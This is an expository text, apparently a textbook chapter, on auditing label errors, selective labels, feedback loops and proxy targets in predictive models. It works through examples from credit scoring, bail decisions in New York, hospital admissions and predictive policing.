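The most direct test for errors is to compare a random sample of records with the original documents. The California State Auditor reviewed the entries for 100 people in CalGang, a police gang database, and found that four agencies lacked adequate support for listing 13 of them and for 131 of the 563 reasons given. If the 100 people were a simple random sample, the estimated share of people listed without adequate support would range from about 8% to 21%. An unsupported entry may still be true. The review covered only people already in the database, so it could not estimate how many gang members the police had left out.

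To find missed cases, auditors have to sample the recorded negatives too. Suppose they re-check 200 town patients with an admission on file and 1,000 without one. They should find about 72 false admissions in the first sample and 23 missed admissions in the second. The rate of 23 in 1,000 is small, but it applies to the 87.5% of town patients with no admission on file, so missed cases are 2% of all town patients. Another 8% have correctly recorded admissions, so one in five true admissions is missing from the files.

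The person a record describes is sometimes the best source for checking it. Researchers working for the Federal Trade Commission helped 1,001 randomly selected consumers review their credit reports, and 262 of them (26%) found at least one error that might affect their credit score. After they disputed the entries, the bureaus changed a report for 206 people. The score changed for 129, and 52 moved into a better risk category. These figures could be too low, because consumers have little reason to dispute errors in their favor and the bureaus decided which disputes to accept. They could also be too high. When the researchers later interviewed 121 people whose disputes had failed at least in part, 37 agreed that the original entry was right.

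### Measuring agreement between annotators

When no source document shows the correct label, auditors can have two people label the same cases independently. For example, two coders could each read the same 200 discharge notes and decide whether each stay was an emergency.

| | Coder B: emergency | Coder B: not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: emergency | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Coder A: not | 20 | 150 | 170 |
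| Total | 40 | 160 | 200 |

They agree on 170 of the 200 notes, or 85%. Much of that could be luck, because both usually answer "not". Coder A chooses "emergency" for 15% of the notes and coder B for 20%. If they did so at random, they would agree on 0.15 × 0.20 + 0.85 × 0.80 = 71% of them. Cohen's kappa is the share of the possible improvement over chance that the coders achieve:

kappa = (0.85 − 0.71) / (1 − 0.71) = 0.48

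A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. Kappa depends on how common each answer is, so auditors should report the full table of the coders' answers. If both coders had answered "emergency" half of the time, the same 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70.

The table also gives a minimum error rate. If every note has one right answer, at least one coder must be wrong in each of the 30 disagreements, so the coders' average error rate is at least 7.5%. It could be much higher, since two coders who follow the same bad instruction will agree on wrong answers.

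### Linking to a second register

Auditors can also link the data to another register and look for contradictions, but the error may be in the second register. HMRC, the British tax authority, checked Child Benefit recipients against Home Office travel data to find claimants who had moved abroad. The National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) explains that the data recorded intentions to travel, so a canceled trip could look like a departure. The data also covered only flights, so people who flew out of Northern Ireland and came home across the land border with Ireland seemed never to have returned.

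In a 2024 pilot of a scheme to reduce Child Benefit fraud, experienced staff first looked for signs of a current job in Britain and dropped 12% of the matches. HMRC removed that check when it expanded the scheme in August 2025. It opened 23,794 enquiries and suspended payments at the start of each. The National Audit Office estimated that 38% of the cases investigated were ineligible, compared with 54% in the pilot. The missing check may not explain all of the difference, because HMRC also searched five years of travel instead of one, and later let people confirm their eligibility by phone without documents. More than 8,000 eligible claimants lost payments without warning, according to the National Audit Office's *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce Child Benefit fraud*. An auditor who finds that two registers disagree should check a sample of the conflicts against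 source documents before deciding which register to correct.

Following up on flagged records can also miss errors. The Texas Tribune and ProPublica found that in 97 Texas counties that checked voters flagged as possible noncitizens, more than 5% of those voters proved to be citizens. The true share may be higher, because some of those who never answered the letters may also be citizens.

### Comparing groups

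The simplest way to compare groups is to count the missing values in each. The counts matter because software often treats a missing value as "no" or zero. If 3% of town patients and 15% of rural patients have no diagnosis on file, the model may rate the rural patients as healthier than they are.

Comparing error rates between groups takes more work. Auditors need roughly 40 true admissions from each group to have about a four-in-five chance of detecting that the files miss 20% of town admissions and 50% of rural ones. If 10% of patients were truly admitted, auditors would need to re-check about 400 randomly chosen patients in each group.

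### Confident learning

Re-checking labels takes a lot of work, so auditors often use a model to select which ones to inspect. One such method is confident learning, developed by Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang.

1. Split the data into parts, and predict each part with a model trained on the others. Every case then has predicted probabilities from a model that never saw its label.
2. For each class, take all the cases with that label and average the probability that the model gave to that class. This average is the class's threshold.
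3. For each case, find the classes whose predicted probability reaches their threshold, and choose the likeliest if there are several. If the choice differs from the recorded label, the case is a suspected error.
4. Count the cases for each pair of recorded and suspected true class, and scale the counts to match the number of cases with each recorded label. This gives estimates of error rates such as m and f.
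5. Rank the suspects, then either remove them before training the final model or send them to people for checking.

Separate thresholds are useful because models are often more confident about some classes than others, but they also make the method risky for uncertain outcomes. Suppose the hospital's model gives an average probability of 0.40 for admission among patients with a recorded admission, and an average of 0.93 for no admission among patients without one. A patient with no recorded admission and a predicted risk of 0.45 meets the 0.40 threshold for admission but not the 0.93 threshold for no admission. The method therefore flags the label as an error, even though the model's predicted probability of no admission is 0.55.

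The proof that the method can find exactly the mislabeled cases assumes that the features determine the true class. A photograph usually shows whether an animal is a fox or a dog, but a patient's history doesn't determine whether an emergency will follow. The proof also assumes that the chance of an error depends only on the true class. This assumption fails if the files omit nearly all rural admissions. The model then learns that rural patients are seldom admitted and doesn't flag the omissions.

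Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) popularized the method in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*. They applied it to ten datasets then commonly used to test models, and five online workers judged each flagged example, or a sample of them in the two largest datasets. On average, 51% of the flagged labels were wrong. The estimated error rate averaged at least 3.3%, and ranged from 0.15% for a set of handwritten digits to 10% for a set of quick sketches. These rates are minimums because nobody checked the examples the method did not flag. In ImageNet, the workers rejected 2,916 labels but agreed on a replacement for only 1,428. Many of the remaining images showed two of the categories at once, or none that a majority could agree on.

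Correcting the labels did not change how the models ranked on the full test sets. On the mislabeled examples, however, larger models reproduced the wrong labels more often than smaller ones. Northcutt and colleagues calculated that if the prevalence of mislabeled images in ImageNet rose by 6%, the small network ResNet-18 would outperform the larger ResNet-50 on corrected labels.

People need to check the examples that the method flags. In CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, the workers confirmed only 54 of 275 suspected errors. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) also found that the examples the method flagged in CIFAR-10 did not match well with the errors that people recognized. Automatically removing flagged examples could therefore delete many that are unusual but correct. Test questions for language models also contain wrong answers, as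 described below.

### Noisier credit files

Records can be less informative for one group than for another even when they aren't false. Blattner and Nelson studied this in *How Costly is Noise?* (2021), using the credit files of 50 million Americans. They measured how well a widely used credit score, VantageScore 3.0, predicted whether mortgage applicants would fall at least 90 days behind on another loan, such as a car loan or credit card, within two years. Using other loans let them include people whose mortgage applications had failed. They inferred minority status from names and addresses and took income estimates from a credit bureau.

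The score's AUC was 0.863 for non-minority applicants and 0.805 for minority applicants. It was 0.787 for the poorest quarter and 0.868 for everyone else. Blattner and Nelson trained their own models on 364,979 applicants to test whether the scoring model caused these gaps. Fitting a separate model to each group, or giving the groups equal weight, hardly changed the gaps.

About half of the gap came from the kinds of files people had. The AUC was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for those with 10 to 14, and minority applicants were about twice as likely as others to have only one or two. The other half was mainly among people with no past default. Lenders may report first defaults less reliably for some groups, which would be label error, or first defaults may be harder to predict for people with unstable incomes. Adding data on payday loans, which the main bureaus often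 lack, did not narrow the gap. Thin files, those with few accounts, therefore seem to contribute more to the gap than wrong entries do, and correcting entries would leave much of it in place. Blattner and Nelson simulated lenders' decisions and estimated that scores equally precise across groups would remove up to half of the disparity in approval rates.

Albanesi and Vamossy (2024), in *Credit Scores*, are more hopeful about better models. Their model predicted default more accurately than a standard credit score for young, low-income and minority borrowers, because it handled poor data better. This is compatible with Blattner and Nelson's findings. In their tests, a more complex model raised the AUC for minority applicants from 0.774 to 0.840, but it also raised the AUC for other applicants from 0.829 to 0.887, so most of the gap remained.

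### Correcting for known error rates

If analysts know m and f, they can train on wrong labels and still aim at the right answer. Training works by adding up a penalty, called the loss, for each prediction and making the total as small as possible. Natarajan and colleagues proposed in 2013 to change the penalty so that the label errors cancel out on average. Write L(yes) for the penalty a prediction would get if the true answer were yes, and L(no) for the penalty if it were no. In the form given by *Peer Loss Functions* (2019), the corrected penalties are

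- for a recorded yes: [(1 − f) × L(yes) − m × L(no)] / (1 − m − f)
- for a recorded no: [(1 − m) × L(no) − f × L(yes)] / (1 − m − f)

Suppose a prediction of "yes" has a penalty of 0 if it is right and 1 if it is wrong. In the town, 20% of patients who had an admission are recorded as "no", and 5% of those who had none are recorded as "yes". With these error rates, the corrected penalty is −0.27 when the record is "yes" and 1.07 when it is "no". Among patients who had an admission, the average penalty is 0.80 × (−0.27) + 0.20 × 1.07, which is 0 apart from rounding. Among patients who had no admission, the average is 1. These averages equal the penalties that correct labels would have given.

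Analysts can also correct the probabilities after training, as *Robust Classification with Noisy Labels Based on Posterior Maximization* (2025) does. With two classes, this means running the misclassification formula backwards:

true rate = (recorded rate − f) / (1 − m − f)

A score of 35% in town becomes 0.30/0.75 = 40%, the patient's true risk.

The weak point of this correction is that it requires the error rates. *Peer Loss Functions* calls this requirement the bottleneck, because earlier methods either assumed the rates or estimated them using extra assumptions, some clean labels, or several labels for each case. Small mistakes in the rates matter when the outcome is uncommon. If the hospital believed that f was 8% instead of 5%, it would correct the town's recorded 12.5% to about 6%, although the true rate is 10%.

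Using the same pair of error rates to correct everyone's records can even widen a false difference between groups. Suppose the hospital has equal numbers of town and rural patients and uses their average miss rate, 35%. The corrected rates are then 12.5% for town patients and 7.5% for rural patients, so a false gap of three points grows to five, even though the overall average is exactly right. Using each group's own miss rate gives 10% for both, but the hospital has to re-check enough records from each group to estimate those miss rates.

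## Outcomes that are recorded only for some people

Re-checking records can correct a wrong label but can't supply one that never existed. A bank finds out whether people repay only if it lends to them. A court finds out whether defendants come back for trial only if a judge releases them, and a hospital may learn that a patient has a disease only if a doctor orders a test. These are called selective labels because an earlier decision affects whose outcomes are recorded.

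People with and without labels usually differ, because the decision-maker was trying to tell them apart, and the files may not show how. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of judges who can see gang tattoos and never release a young defendant who has one. If tattoos predict higher risk and the files don't mention them, a model trained on released defendants learns the risk of young people without tattoos and applies it to all young people.

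Collecting ten times as many records of the same kind wouldn't help, because it would only add more young people without tattoos. Testing the model on a random part of the same files doesn't help either, because that measures only how well it ranks released defendants.

### What the missing outcomes could be

Suppose a bank receives 10,000 loan applications and approves 70% of them. Of the 7,000 borrowers, 5% default, which is 350 people. If none of the 3,000 refused applicants would have defaulted, the default rate among all applicants would be 350/10,000 = 3.5%. If all of them would have, it would be 3,350/10,000 = 33.5%. In general, if a is the share approved and d is the default rate among them,

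a × d ≤ default rate among all applicants ≤ a × d + (1 − a)

The range is as wide as the share of applicants refused, here 30 percentage points. With a million applications and the same percentages, it would still run from 3.5% to 33.5%.

The same uncertainty affects comparisons between the bank's old choices and a new model. Suppose the new model would also approve 7,000 people: 6,000 whom the bank approved, of whom 240 defaulted, and 1,000 whom it refused. The new default rate could be anything from 240/7,000 = 3.4% to 1,240/7,000 = 17.7%, so the bank can't tell from its files whether the new model beats the old rate of 5%. It would do so if fewer than 110 of the 1,000 defaulted. If the model approved only people whom the bank had also approved, the bank would already have every outcome it needed.

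### Ways to narrow the range

The usual shortcut is to assume that refused applicants would have behaved like approved ones with the same recorded features. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) combines this with a second assumption, that every kind of applicant has some chance of approval, to obtain single estimates of accuracy and fairness. Without such assumptions, it can give only ranges. The first assumption would fail if decision-makers saw something predictive that the data omit, such as gang tattoos. The second is rarely reasonable, according to *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018), because the cases that people find easiest to refuse never get a label. If a bank always refuses applicants without an income, reweighting its borrowers cannot show how those applicants would repay.

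A weaker assumption is that outcomes differ by no more than a set limit between selected and unselected people with the same recorded features. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) develops methods for bounding this difference. Suppose the bank's model predicts that 8% of the refused applicants would default. If the bank's staff noticed warning signs that aren't in the files, the true rate may be higher, and an analyst might assume it is at most three times as high. The refused group's rate is then between 8% and 24%, and the rate among all applicants is between 5.9% and 10.7%. The analyst can't determine from the data whether three is the right limit, so a careful audit reports how large the factor would have to be to change the conclusion.

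In 2017, Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed contraction, a method that compares lenient and strict decision-makers using only recorded outcomes. Suppose two judges each hear 1,000 similar cases. The lenient judge releases 900 defendants, of whom 135 miss a court date, and the strict judge releases 800, of whom 110 do. An analyst takes the lenient judge's 900 releases and removes the 100 with the highest model risk scores. If 50 of those missed court, the remaining 800 include only 85 who did, so choosing the extra detentions by model score would have led to fewer missed court dates than the strict judge's choices did.

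Contraction requires that judges get similar cases, which in practice means assigning cases at random. It can also credit the model with the lenient judge's skill if that judge is unusually good at detecting risks that the files omit. It can't evaluate a policy that would release anyone the lenient judge detained.

The remedy that requires the fewest assumptions is to approve a small random share of the applicants the bank would otherwise refuse. If the bank lends to 300 of these 3,000 applicants, chosen by lottery, and 60 default, the estimated default rate for the refused group is 20%. The estimate for all applicants is then 9.5%, with a 95% interval from about 8% to 11%. When the bank trains its next model, it counts each of the 300 ten times. The lottery accounts for unrecorded differences between applicants as well as recorded ones, because neither affects who is chosen.

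Collecting the missing outcomes this way results in 60 defaults, and in some fields the harm would be far greater. An inspectorate can easily add random visits, and a hospital can offer extra tests, but a court can hardly release dangerous defendants at random. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the general difficulty that, where people trust only humans to decide, the evaluation data come from the same decisions that a new system is meant to improve.

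### Bail decisions in New York

Kleinberg and colleagues used several of these methods on 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. Judges released 73.6% of them before trial, and 15.2% of those released later missed a court date, the only risk judges were supposed to consider under New York law. The team trained a model on released defendants, using their age, current charge and criminal record but not their race. Its AUC was 0.707 on separate test cases, which also included only released defendants.

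The first result doesn't require guessing how jailed defendants would have behaved. Judges released 48.5% of the defendants whom the model placed in the riskiest 1%, and 56.3% of those released missed court. Judges might have known this and accepted the risk because they considered jail very harmful. The team tested that explanation using differences in leniency between judges. Within a courthouse and period, a defendant's judge depended mainly on who was working that day.

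The most lenient fifth of judges released 82.9% of defendants. The next fifth detained 6.6 percentage points more and had 9.9% fewer missed court dates. If those judges had detained the highest-risk defendants first, all their extra detentions would have come from the riskiest 12% of defendants, but only about a third did. Adding detentions to the lenient judges' decisions in order of predicted risk would have achieved the same 9.9% reduction with 2.8 points more detention, or a 20.1% reduction with 6.6 points more. A model trained on the lenient judges' releases was roughly correct about the outcomes of other judges' releases, which suggests that the lenient judges were not unusually skilled.

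The study's best-known figures come from a simulation in which the model decides every case and therefore releases some people whom judges had jailed. For these people, the team filled in the outcomes of released defendants with similar features. The version published in 2018 estimates 24.7% fewer missed court dates with the same number of people in jail, or 41.9% fewer people in jail with the same number of missed dates. When the team assumed the worst case, that everyone the most lenient judges detained would have missed court, the gains shrank to about 14% and 19%. Missing outcomes could therefore account for much of the estimated gain, but not all of it.

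Another objection is that the simulation assumes judges always follow the model. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, note that people who use such tools frequently override them. Albright (2024) studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases and not others. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 50% in borderline cases, and some judges followed the recommendations more than others. Albright's explanation is that a recommendation protects a judge's reputation if the defendant later commits a violent offense. A tool's effect thus depends partly on judges' incentives, which accuracy tests don't measure. Liu and colleagues add that courts often introduce these tools along with other reforms, which makes it hard to tell what the tools achieved.

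Judges may also have aims beyond court attendance. Kleinberg and colleagues found that the model's choices would also have reduced re-arrests by 11.1% and left the minority share of the jail population almost unchanged, at 90.1% instead of 88.9%. They couldn't check aims that the files don't record. Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* reports a narrower claim from a later paper by Ashesh Rambachan, that at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. That leaves open how well most of the other judges predict.

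Missing outcomes also make discrimination hard to measure, because comparing error rates between racial groups requires outcomes for jailed defendants. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2020) develops quasi-experimental methods to work around this problem in bail cases.

### When a model selects its own training data

In New York, judges determined which outcomes the files contained. Once a model guides the decisions, it influences its own future training data. The model directs attention to certain people or places, that attention produces records, and the model is retrained on those records. This can happen in lending, hiring, welfare investigations and police patrols.

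*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives a small example in which retraining makes a lending model worse. Suppose every loan applicant would repay, one in ten has a certain feature, and the model can favor that feature or ignore it. If the lender had everyone's outcomes, the best model would ignore it. But if the lender's first model favors the feature even slightly, the lender approves only the applicants who have it. They all repay, so retraining raises the weight on the feature to its maximum. The lender keeps refusing the other nine in ten, who would also have repaid, and the mistake doesn't appear in its records because they contain outcomes only for approved applicants.

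Their remedy keeps the refused applicants in the training data and replaces each missing outcome with a pessimistic penalty, based on an assumed range for that person's chance of repaying. They prove that each retraining step then produces a model within a certain distance of the one that full data would give. The distance shrinks as the lender refuses fewer people or narrows the ranges. In a simulated lending market, the method performed nearly as well as retraining with every outcome known. It still depends on each assumed range containing the person's true chance of repaying.

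*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyzes the loop mathematically. In its model, a police officer patrols one of two areas each day, and an urn contains a red ball for each incident recorded in area A and a black ball for each incident recorded in area B.

1. Draw a ball at random, and send the officer to the area of that color.
2. Put the ball back.
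3. If the officer finds a crime, add another ball of the same color.

In the model, the officer finds crime at the area's true rate, patrols don't deter anyone, and only the officer's discoveries enter the records. Patrols should end up in proportion to crime.

If both areas have the same crime rate, each should get half of the patrols. Instead, the split settles at a level that depends on the starting balls and on chance in the early draws. With one ball of each color at the start, every final split is equally likely. With six red balls and four black ones, area A gets 60% of patrols on average, so an imbalance in the old records is never corrected.

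If the officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B, area B should get 0.11/0.21 = 52.4% of patrols. When the urn holds equal numbers of balls for A and B, B receives 52.4% of the new balls. But once B has 52.4% of the balls, it receives 54.8% of the next ones, because the officer now goes there more often and is also more likely to find a crime on each visit. B's share of new balls is always higher than its share of the urn, so its share of patrols approaches 100%.

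Approaching the limit can take an extremely long time. Starting from ten balls of each color, and without lucky streaks for either area, B would reach 90% of patrols only after about 350 billion recorded incidents. The shift is faster when crime rates differ more or older records are dropped sooner. Ensign and colleagues simulated two areas of Oakland, California, with estimated rates of 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents a day, and gave each ball a 1% chance of being removed each round. Over 1,000 days, the busier area came to receive essentially all patrols, although its fair share was 56.7%.

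Reports from residents weaken the feedback loop because residents report crime regardless of where officers patrol. If reports and discoveries count equally and both match the true rates, the urn formula gives the busier Oakland area about 60% of patrols, an error of three points instead of 43. But residents don't report crime equally everywhere. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of Bogotá by Akpinar and colleagues. In that simulation, models trained on victims' reports predicted fewer hotspots in districts where fewer victims report, whatever the actual crime rate.

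Ensign and colleagues also propose discarding discoveries in proportion to how often the officer visits each area. Suppose A gets 90 visits and B gets 10, and each visit has a 10% chance of finding a crime. The officer finds nine incidents in A and one in B. Discarding 90% of A's and 10% of B's leaves 0.9 for each, which matches their equal crime rates. The correction works only while the officer still visits both areas and finds crime at its true rate in each. Sending the officer to a random area each day would also reveal the true rates, for the same reason the bank's lottery works.

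### Evidence from Oakland, Los Angeles and Baltimore

The Oakland figures came from an earlier simulation by Kristian Lum and William Isaac, *To predict and serve?* (2016). They used a national health survey and a synthetic population of the city to estimate where drug users lived, and found them spread fairly evenly. Police recorded about 200 times as many drug arrests in two mainly non-white, low-income areas as elsewhere. Lum and Isaac then ran the published algorithm of PredPol, which sold crime forecasts to police, on the city's drug records for each day of 2011. It would have targeted Black residents at roughly twice the rate of white residents. To add feedback, they assumed that police find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sends them. The gap between the algorithm's forecasts for the targeted areas and for the rest of the city then kept growing.

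The simulation assumes that the national survey describes Oakland and that people use drugs near home. The 20% is also an assumption, so the simulation shows that a feedback loop can arise, but not how strong a real one is. According to Mic's *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, PredPol replied that it doesn't forecast drug crime, because police can enforce drug laws selectively. In HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum answers that any police data are likely to reflect uneven recording, and that the feedback result holds even if the estimates of drug use are wrong. Lum's first point is correct, but the size of the distortion depends heavily on the type of crime.

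Field evidence comes from a trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles police between 2011 and 2013. Officers got a daily map of 20 target areas from either an algorithm or a human analyst, with the source chosen at random each day. The maps targeted burglary, car theft and theft from cars, which victims usually report themselves. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) found no significant difference in the racial makeup of arrests between algorithm days and analyst days. On algorithm days, total arrests in each division were the same or slightly lower. Arrests inside the target areas roughly doubled, but not relative to the amount of crime there.

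The Markup (2021) points out that PredPol's founders carried out this analysis. The trial is also limited because it compared the algorithm with human analysts, who may have been biased themselves, and alternated days between the two, so it couldn't show what happens after years of following the algorithm alone. The doubled arrests would matter a great deal in a system trained on arrests, and Brantingham and colleagues themselves say that pessimism may be justified if forecasts use arrests or crimes that police have discretion over.

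The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021) examined PredPol's actual forecasts. In Haverhill, Massachusetts, the software recommended patrols in neighborhoods with three times the city's average Latino population. This shows who would receive more patrols, but without an independent measure of crime, it doesn't show whether the forecasts were wrong.

Semsar and colleagues simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore, comparing predictive policing with the older practice of sending officers to places with many past crimes. Both methods developed feedback bias. Predictive policing was fairer and more accurate on average over the 300 days, but its bias grew faster, so the ranking could reverse in a longer simulation. Using all crime records from 2018 and 2019, some of the models sent a growing share of officers to White neighborhoods, the opposite of the Oakland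 result.

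## How a target variable is chosen and when it misleads

A model trained on correct records of the right people can still mislead if its target is poorly chosen. Choosing the target is part of problem formulation, which means turning a vague aim, such as finding the patients who need help, into a column of data that a model can learn to predict.

*Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) gives a detailed account of how a target variable was chosen. One author spent six months as a data scientist at a large American e-commerce company. A subsidiary of the company sold "leads" to car dealers, which were the details of people with poor credit who wanted a car loan. Its managers wanted to improve the quality of the leads, and the target variable changed several times.

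1. The managers had different ideas of quality, and agreed that a good lead was someone a dealer could finance.
2. Dealers had different lending rules, so the team tried to predict which dealer would approve which person. Few dealers shared their decisions, so there wasn't enough data.
3. Credit scores strongly affect approval, so the team turned to those. It had them for only about a tenth of the leads, and only as ranges such as 476 to 525.
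4. Market research suggested that a score above 500 made approval much more likely. The target became whether a person's score was above 500.

The team's models did little better than a coin toss on people whose range straddled 500, and the company halted the project.

The versions would have treated borrowers differently, though each change looked like a practical adjustment. Matching people to dealers would have given most of them some chance of a loan, but it would have repeated any bias in the dealers' past decisions. The 500 cutoff might have led dealers to consider people they used to overlook, but it would have shut out everyone below it, including people like those the dealers had financed before. Passi and Barocas report that the team never explicitly debated these ethical implications. The available data, the cost of buying more and the needs of the business shaped the choice.

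### What data scientists trade off

In *Measurement as Bricolage* (2025), Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues interviewed 15 data scientists, eight in education and seven in health care, about how they chose targets. The interviewees balanced five criteria: validity (whether the target captures what they mean to measure), predictability, simplicity, portability to other places, and the resources required. When a target failed on one criterion, they used one of five strategies to find a better one.

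| Strategy | What it involves | Example from the interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Piggybacking | Reusing a target from earlier work | For college admissions, whether a student's grade average exceeds 3.0 |
| Composing | Combining several outcomes | "Work ethic" as the gap between a student's grades and what test scores would predict |
| Swapping | Replacing one outcome with another | Kidney complications of diabetes instead of heart complications |
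| Bridging | Predicting a cheap outcome and checking it against a better, scarcer one | Performance in an early online lesson, checked against reading tests |
| Refining | Adjusting the definition | A definition of an animal disease, revised 20 to 30 times with a vet |

One data scientist switched the prediction target from heart complications to kidney complications because the heart outcome was hard to predict. But some of the model's features were lab measurements closely related to the definition of the kidney outcome, so good performance may have meant little. Interviewees often tolerated flaws in validity, but several had fixed cutoffs for predictive performance, such as an AUC of 0.7. This favors outcomes that are easy to predict over those that matter most.

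One interviewee abandoned a model that accurately predicted the results of celiac disease tests, because only patients who already looked sick to their doctors had been tested and the clinic wanted to use the model on everyone. This problem, called selective labels, did not show up in the accuracy score. Guerdan and colleagues recruited people from their own professional networks and asked them to recall past projects, so their study shows how such choices are made but not how often they go wrong.

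### How a proxy departs from the aim

Some proxy targets, such as arrests and health-care costs, record how an institution responded to people. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) gives another example, Facebook's system for predicting suicide risk, whose target was whether someone had assessed a person to be at high risk. A model trained on such a target learns to imitate the assessors, so high accuracy doesn't show that the assessors were right.

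A proxy can also measure only part of a wider aim. An employer who wants good salespeople may predict sales, which leaves out whether they are polite to customers or help their coworkers. Combining several outcomes can help, but someone then has to decide how much each one counts.

A different problem arises when the outcome depends on the decision the model will guide. Wang and colleagues describe a hospital model that rated patients with asthma as lower-risk because doctors had been sending them to intensive care, where better treatment reduced their risk. Suppose that frail patients at the imaginary hospital have a 40% chance of an emergency admission without extra care and a 20% chance with it, and that all of them received it in the past. Another group has a 25% chance and received no extra care. The recorded rates are therefore 20% for the frail patients and 25% for the others, so a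 hospital that followed the model would give the extra-care places to the others, and the frail patients' risk would return to 40%.

Liu and colleagues describe models that avoid this problem by predicting what would happen without the intervention. As with selective labels, analysts need records of everything that influenced both the past decision and the outcome, as well as some similar patients who did not receive the care, but this hospital has no such patients.

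### Predicting risk when the question is who would benefit

The people at highest risk aren't always those who would benefit most from help, as in the US program of job services for unemployed people. If a hospital has room for only one of these two groups, choosing patients by predicted risk can exclude those who would benefit most.

| | Admission risk without extra care | Admission risk with extra care | Admissions prevented per 100 patients |
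|---|---|---|---|
| Very ill | 60% | 55% | 5 |
| Moderately ill | 30% | 10% | 20 |

Ranking patients by risk puts the very ill first, although extra care would prevent four times as many admissions among the moderately ill. The benefit of extra care is harder to predict than risk because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the care. Estimating benefit requires a randomized trial or strong assumptions, while ordinary records from before the program are enough to estimate risk.

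In *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources*, Sharma and Wilder (2024) compared choosing people by risk with choosing them by predicted benefit, using data from five randomized trials. The trials tested grants to very poor families in India, job training, a licorice solution for sore throats after surgery, acupuncture for headaches, and small school classes in Tennessee. Choosing by risk tended to do better than choosing at random, but the confidence intervals overlapped in all five trials. Choosing by predicted benefit clearly did better than choosing by risk only in the Tennessee trial. In most of the others, the data were too few or too crude to predict who would benefit.

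Sharma and Wilder then simulated a much better model by letting the ranking use people's actual outcomes. Choosing by benefit now won clearly in all five trials. No real program has those outcomes in advance, so this result suggests the possible gain from better data rather than what a program could expect today.

The same decision can also affect people with similar risk scores very differently. Cook County, Illinois, used predictions of missed court dates and new crimes to recommend supervised release, which there means electronic monitoring. Liu and colleagues estimate that monitoring reduced missed court dates more, on average, for white non-Hispanic defendants than for Black and white Hispanic defendants, and that its effects differed substantially even at similar levels of risk. They caution that these estimates are not enough to set policy.

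Choosing by risk can still be reasonable. For example, a hospital may decide that the sickest patients have the strongest claim even if they gain less. Liu and colleagues argue that institutions should state and debate such a preference openly, because using a risk score otherwise builds it in without anyone having chosen it.

### Equal offending, unequal records

A model can match its records perfectly and still be wrong about the people they describe. For example, suppose 20% of the people in each of two groups commit an offense in a given year. The police detect 30% of the offenders in group A and 60% of those in group B, and never record an innocent person.

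| Per 1,000 people | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Offenders | 200 | 200 |
| Offenders detected | 60 | 120 |
| Recorded rate | 6% | 12% |

If two groups contain the same share of offenders, but police detect offenders in group B at twice the rate of those in group A, police records will misrepresent the groups' relative risk. A model perfectly calibrated to those records will rate group B as twice as risky if its features reveal who belongs to which group. Rechecking the records or testing the model's calibration against them wouldn't reveal the problem, because each record correctly states whether police detected an offense.

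Individual decisions also differ by group. If a court treats a score of 9% or more as high risk, it classifies members of group A as high risk once their true risk reaches 30%, but members of group B once theirs reaches 15%.

An auditor can't detect this problem from the records alone, because the same 6% and 12% would appear if 10% of group A and 20% of group B offended and the police detected 60% of offenders in both groups. In that case, group B really would be twice as risky. To tell the two situations apart, the auditor needs evidence from outside the police files, such as a survey of offending.

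### When an extra feature makes predictions worse

*Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) proves that when a model's target is a proxy, adding a feature can worsen its predictions of the intended outcome. Analysts often include every feature they have, expecting useful ones to improve the predictions and useless ones to do no harm. The paper's rule is to drop a feature if, among people who are alike in all the other features, it correlates with the proxy in one direction and with the intended outcome in the other.

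Suppose two men were each arrested three times last year. The first lives where police detect 60% of offenses, so his three arrests suggest about 5 offenses. The second lives where they detect 30%, so his suggest about 10. If each man's offending moves halfway back toward an average of 4 offenses a year, the first will commit about 4.5 offenses this year and the second about 7.

| | Heavily policed area | Lightly policed area |
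|---|---|---|
| Arrests last year | 3 | 3 |
| Estimated offenses last year | 5 | 10 |
| Expected offenses this year | 4.5 | 7 |
| Expected arrests this year | 2.7 | 2.1 |

Suppose two men have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a more heavily policed neighborhood. A model that predicts arrests from past arrests alone gives them the same score. If the analysts add neighborhood, the model correctly predicts more arrests for the man in the heavily policed area. But he is likely to commit fewer offenses than the other man, because the same number of arrests under heavier policing suggests less offending. His higher score is therefore wrong as a prediction of offending.

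In the general case, let Z be the feature in question and X all the others. Among people with the same X, a model without Z gives everyone the same score, while a model with Z spreads the scores out. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues' proof implies that adding Z changes the average squared error, measured against the intended outcome Y, by

V − 2C

where V is the average variance of the larger model's scores among people with the same X, and C is the average covariance between those scores and Y among the same people. V cannot be negative. If the scores move in the opposite direction from Y, C is negative and the error must rise. The rule about opposite correlations follows when the prediction is linear in Z, which is always so for a yes-or-no feature.

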